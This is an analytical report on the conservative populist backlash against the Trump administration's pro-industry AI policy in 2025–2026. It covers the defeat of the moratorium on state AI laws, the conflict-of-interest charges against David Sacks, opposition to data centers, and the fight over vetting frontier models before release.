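Miller opened with two scenes from the same week. In the passage posted by the Institute for Family Studies, Melania Trump stands among tech executives at the White House and says AI may be "the greatest engine of progress" in American history. Less than a mile away, Hawley gives a hotel ballroom "a different message". The contrast was fair, because Trump hosted the executives for dinner on the evening of Hawley's speech. AP News' *Trump hosts tech titans — but not Musk — at White House* (2025) called the dinner part of a "delicate two-way courtship", in which Trump enjoyed the attention and the companies wanted to stay on his good side. In *Trump's Biggest Fans Furious at His Embrace of AI*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins reported that the activist Laura Loomer wrote that there wasn't "a single Trump supporter" who would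 be happy to see the photograph.

Miller's most useful source, Adam Thierer, disagreed with the populists. Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute's excerpt from the article, *Maga vs AI*, quotes him on a "vocal and growing group of conservatives" who doubt the benefits of innovation itself. He said they had joined Republicans who were still angry that tech companies had thrown Trump off their platforms, an older grudge that Dean Ball had described to The Verge. The conservatives who doubt innovation sound more like the speakers at NatCon, and Thierer had less reason than Bannon to exaggerate their numbers.

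Raw Story's *'MAGA is getting worried'* quotes at length from Politico's story, "Trump loves AI, and the MAGA world is getting worried", which traced the backlash to Trump's AI Action Plan, released in late July. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene complained that AI could cause mass poverty by replacing workers and that data centers could harm the water supply. Days later Bannon compared the pursuit of superintelligence to "summoning the demon". Hawley's speech came more than a month after that, so in Politico's chronology NatCon came late in a dispute that had been going on all summer.

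The dispute was already visible on 29 May, when Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) reported that Trump's embrace of AI was testing his movement's populism. The article followed a warning about entry-level office jobs from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei is presumably the unnamed executive whom Hawley later cited at NatCon. Bannon said on his program that the technology "may have tremendous upside for man" but also had an "unlimited dark side and downside". He made nearly the same points at NatCon three months later.

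Axios also recorded a disagreement that the September stories tended to understate. The activist Charlie Kirk expected AI to hurt college-educated Democrats first and thought people who work with their hands would "likely be spared", while Hawley told NatCon that truckers would lose their jobs almost at once. A conservative movement that shared Kirk's view would have much less reason to turn on Trump.

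Evotek's *Trump’s AI Ambition Sparks Deep Division Among MAGA Conservatives* preserves the White House reply to Politico. It is an unsigned rewrite on a minor technology site and appears to follow the original closely. Spokesperson Liz Huston said Trump was committed to keeping American dominance over China and that AI's productivity would benefit workers and lower prices. She did not address the critics' complaints about children, faith or the companies' power.

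The rewrite also quotes an anonymous former Republican strategist whose forecast held up better than the headline. The strategist said that conservative theory often doesn't survive the industry's money and influence. But Brendan Steinhauser predicted a parents' revolt on the scale of the early Tea Party, the anti-government movement that shook the Republican Party after 2009. Steinhauser had an interest in such a revolt because he runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for guardrails on the technology.

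### The defeat of the moratorium

Both stories could point to one real victory for the critics. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Axios reported that they hoped to avoid a patchwork of rules across the country. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* says the provision was added so quietly that opposition picked up only after the House vote. Bannon, Greene and religious conservatives then ended up on the same side as union leaders and Senator Bernie Sanders.

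The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Seventeen Republican governors had publicly opposed it, according to one of the statements Tech Policy Press collected in July. Thierer, who works for the losing side, called the defeat "a major moment in American technology policy".

The vote is weaker evidence of a populist revolt than its margin suggests. Every Democrat who voted either opposed the provision or chose not to defend it, and senators often join the winning side once the result is clear. Some Republicans objected only to the timing. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", but Wilkins quotes her as wanting Congress to pass federal protections before it blocked the states. She was asking for better terms, which the industry could in principle have met.

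After the defeat, the White House was already looking for ways around the Senate when Hawley asked NatCon to keep preemption from being revived. The same July statement objects that the Action Plan told the Federal Communications Commission to review state AI laws and cut off AI-related federal funding to states with strong protections.

### Sacks and Andreessen

David Sacks became the critics' main target because he ran the policy they disliked. Sacks, an investor and co-host of the technology podcast "All-In", was the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency during Trump's first year back in office. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, a report for Axios, Basu (2026) describes the approach he helped build as moving fast, removing regulation and treating China as a bigger threat than any catastrophe AI might cause. Populists who wanted slower development or stronger state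 laws were therefore opposing Sacks directly.

The New York Times added a second complaint, about money, in "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends", published on 30 November 2025. Its main allegation, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks*, was that Sacks had promoted policies, such as looser limits on chip exports, that could benefit his own holdings and those of his associates. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* reports that the Times found Sacks or his firm, Craft Ventures, had 438 investments in software or hardware companies that present themselves as AI businesses.

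Sacks denied the charge. He said that five Times reporters had spent months looking for a conflict of interest and that he had "debunked in detail" their claims. His lawyer called the article a "hit piece" and a willful misunderstanding of his role, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. Dozens of friends in the industry defended him online.

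The count of 438 AI stakes is less damning than it looks, because many software companies had begun to call themselves AI companies by 2025 and a venture investor would hold hundreds of such stakes almost automatically. It also doesn't show that any particular decision made Sacks richer. The ethics waivers are a more serious problem for him. They allowed him to work on matters that conflict-of-interest law might otherwise have barred, and a critic interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) called them a "sham" that lacked any rigorous analysis. Even if individual accusations were false, as Sacks says, he could still have needed the waivers because his interests overlapped with his job.

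Bovard and Hawley had made a different accusation at NatCon. They objected to what technologists believe and what their products do to people, and neither objection depended on what shares Sacks owned.

The case against Marc Andreessen was weaker. He did not run White House policy as Sacks did, and reporters mostly cited him as a familiar representative of the tech right. His deleted post mocking Pope Leo gave critics better grounds for attacking him. He received a formal role later, in March 2026, when Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, together with Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

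Sacks left his job as AI and crypto czar that same week. Reuters reported on 26 March that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, a status that lets people keep private jobs while serving for up to 130 days. The Daily Signal reported that he had not served those days consecutively. The Verge's report, which the institute excerpted as *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), noted that people had been asking why he was still in the job after more than a year. He became co-chair of the science council with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser.

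That is an advisory post and formally a demotion, but he seems to have lost little influence. Basu described him in September 2026 as an outside adviser with direct access to the president, and CBS News still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in a headline that month. In early October, Trump announced a new czar to lead what he calls a "Super Intelligence Force" (Chen, 2026, *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

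### Who was winning at the end of 2025

In November, two months after the conference, reporters disagreed about whether the backlash was working. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* found the populists "losing momentum". Its evidence was mostly about competition policy. The Justice Department had approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz, and a court ruling on Google's search business had disappointed those who wanted a breakup. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass said some White House officials shared his group's worries about addictive products and market power, but the people Trump listened to on AI did not.

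Other reports from that month described the populists as gaining influence. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that the nonprofit arm of the AI industry's political fund had started running advertisements calling for some federal standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property. The spending suggests that the industry thought these complaints had spread beyond conferences. A Daily Herald report described Republicans as divided over the president's support for the industry. It also quoted Steinhauser, who blamed a "small cabal of tech bros" and said that "MAGA is his base, and MAGA is not for this."

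These accounts are compatible. Axios was describing influence over the government, where the populists were weak, while the others were describing discontent among politicians and activists, which was rising. The remaining disagreement was over whether that discontent would eventually become influence.

The first test came over preemption in December, when Trump signed an order against state AI laws, doing by himself part of what the Senate had refused to do. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but it can direct federal agencies to pressure the states. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* reported that Trump and Sacks had "quietly scaled back" the order. The populists had failed to stop it, but the scaling back suggests that the White House was worried about a fight with its own side.

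In the same month, Bannon told Axios that the "tech bros will be the first to jump ship" when the midterm campaign turned ugly (*Trump bets party, presidency on AI*, 2025). They had not done so by late September 2026, when Basu reported that Sacks had given his blessing to a midterm operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules.

Bannon's other claims were about voters. In January 2026 he told The Daily Signal, for *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that fear of losing jobs to AI was a major reason for Trump's decline among young adults. The article cites polling in which Trump's approval among them had dropped 42 points in a year, but the polling doesn't show how much of the drop was due to AI. Axios gave more direct evidence of general unease, reporting that "poll after poll" found deep concern about AI, especially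 among the young and people nervous about their jobs. That concern was not specific to Republicans, and *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) likewise covered American voters in general.

### Data centers and the fight over model testing

In 2026 the complaint that spread furthest was about data centers. In February, the Australian Financial Review's *Trump's Tech Push Sparks MAGA Revolt* (2026) reported that federal support for large data centers had stirred opposition in local communities, and that Republicans feared it would cost them support in that year's elections. By August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) described a fight between Trump's circle and activists with ties to the Tea Party. The White House was slow to adjust its message. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a moratorium, an official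 told Axios that "Democrats want to stifle innovation", which did not address the conservatives who had the same complaint.

Steinhauser's comparison with the Tea Party therefore looks more apt than it did in 2025, though he had expected parents to revolt over AI's effects on children. Speakers at NatCon had said little about electricity, water or land. The backlash that the September stories predicted may have come from local residents, but for reasons that Greene had raised and Hawley had mostly left out.

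A dispute over testing was closer to the conference's concerns, since Hawley had asked at NatCon for federal inspection of frontier systems. In May 2026, eight months after the conference, Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed officials enough that they considered reviewing the most advanced models before release. More than 60 Trump allies then made a request similar to Hawley's, writing to the president in support of government approval for potentially dangerous systems, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Their letter attacked "unelected elites" who experiment on the public without safeguards.

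For a few days the populists appeared to have the advantage. *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026), another article posted by the Institute for Family Studies, said on 19 May that the pro-tech group was "in danger of being overtaken" by a safety movement within MAGA. That same week, Trump scrapped the planned order after Sacks conveyed the industry's objections, The Daily Beast reported, citing Politico. Kleinman, who wanted the government to act, told Fortune (2026) that Sacks and the Silicon Valley faction had prevailed "for now", but that public opinion was "solidifying on both the left and the right" against them.

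Sacks objected that the draft plan would have given the government 90 days to review a model, which he and industry leaders warned was far too long in frontier AI. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports Sacks's estimate that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China. By that estimate, a review would use up between a third and half of the lead. The objection is serious, but it assumes that delaying a release also delays research. A company could keep developing its next model while officials tested the current one.

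Trump signed a weaker order in early June, and people on both sides called it a success. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that Kremer, an activist in the campaign for limits on AI, claimed it as a win. Basu describes the order as a plan that Trump "watered down" at the industry's request. Basu's reading is better supported, since the activists had asked for government approval before release and got much less. Kremer could still fairly claim progress, because in 2025 the administration had been trying to remove rules on AI, and by the following June the argument was over how strong a new one should be.

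The dispute inside the government had also moved away from the one at NatCon. After Sacks left, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, competed for control of the response to powerful new models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Both were worried about security, and neither was arguing for the right to a vocation that Hawley had championed.

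Trump settled some of the uncertainty in September. He called the fear of a superintelligence that could threaten humanity a hoax and said he would not allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. Sacks told CBS News in a separate interview that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In a Semafor column, *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, Gold (2026) saw the promise of a new czar as an attempt to counter the industry's bad publicity and doubted that it would work.

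Basu concluded that month that the alliance between MAGA and Silicon Valley had proved "remarkably durable". That only partly answers the question the September 2025 stories raised, whether courting the industry would hurt Trump politically. He kept his technology advisers, but opposition to them spread from a few well-known figures to local activists and the signers of the May letter. The letter reflects only activists' views, and the fight over data centers involved people of both parties, so neither shows how many Republican voters would punish Trump over AI.

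The same few people also supplied much of the evidence for a revolt. Bannon appears in nearly every account from May 2025 to January 2026, and reporters went back to Steinhauser for the same point about the base. Their predictions deserve less weight than the Senate vote or the letter, because Republicans had to put their names to those.

### NatCon in 2026

The conference moved to other subjects when it met in Jerusalem on 6–8 October 2026. In *Израиль станет площадкой для международного форума национал-консерваторов*, a preview for the Russian-language Israeli site MigNews, Рудич (2026) listed national sovereignty, cultural heritage and Israel's social cohesion among the themes, but did not list AI.

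Israel dominated the reports afterward. In *NatCon's pro-Israel conference hides a deeper split on the Right*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote in UnHerd that the New Right was no longer the energetic and mostly unified movement it had been, partly because of the Iran war and Americans' souring views of Israel. In *The battle to keep the American right on Israel's side*, a column for The Jewish Chronicle, Green (2026) focused on a panel about young conservatives losing sympathy for Israel. He listed grievances he hears from the New Right, including pornography, offshored jobs and mass immigration, but did not mention AI.

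The lack of AI coverage from the Jerusalem meeting is poor evidence that national conservatives had lost interest in AI. The meeting took place in Israel during a quarrel about Israel, so coverage was likely to focus on that. Israel also received most of the attention at the 2025 conference in Washington, even though several speakers there attacked the AI industry.

There may have been no Washington conference in 2026 to compare with the 2025 one. *NatCon Conference Dials Up Islamophobia (on Israel's Behalf)* (Berger, 2026), a hostile article for Antiwar.com, calls the Jerusalem meeting "this year's" conference, which suggests that it replaced an American one. If so, the right's argument over AI continued that year without the conference that had made it famous.
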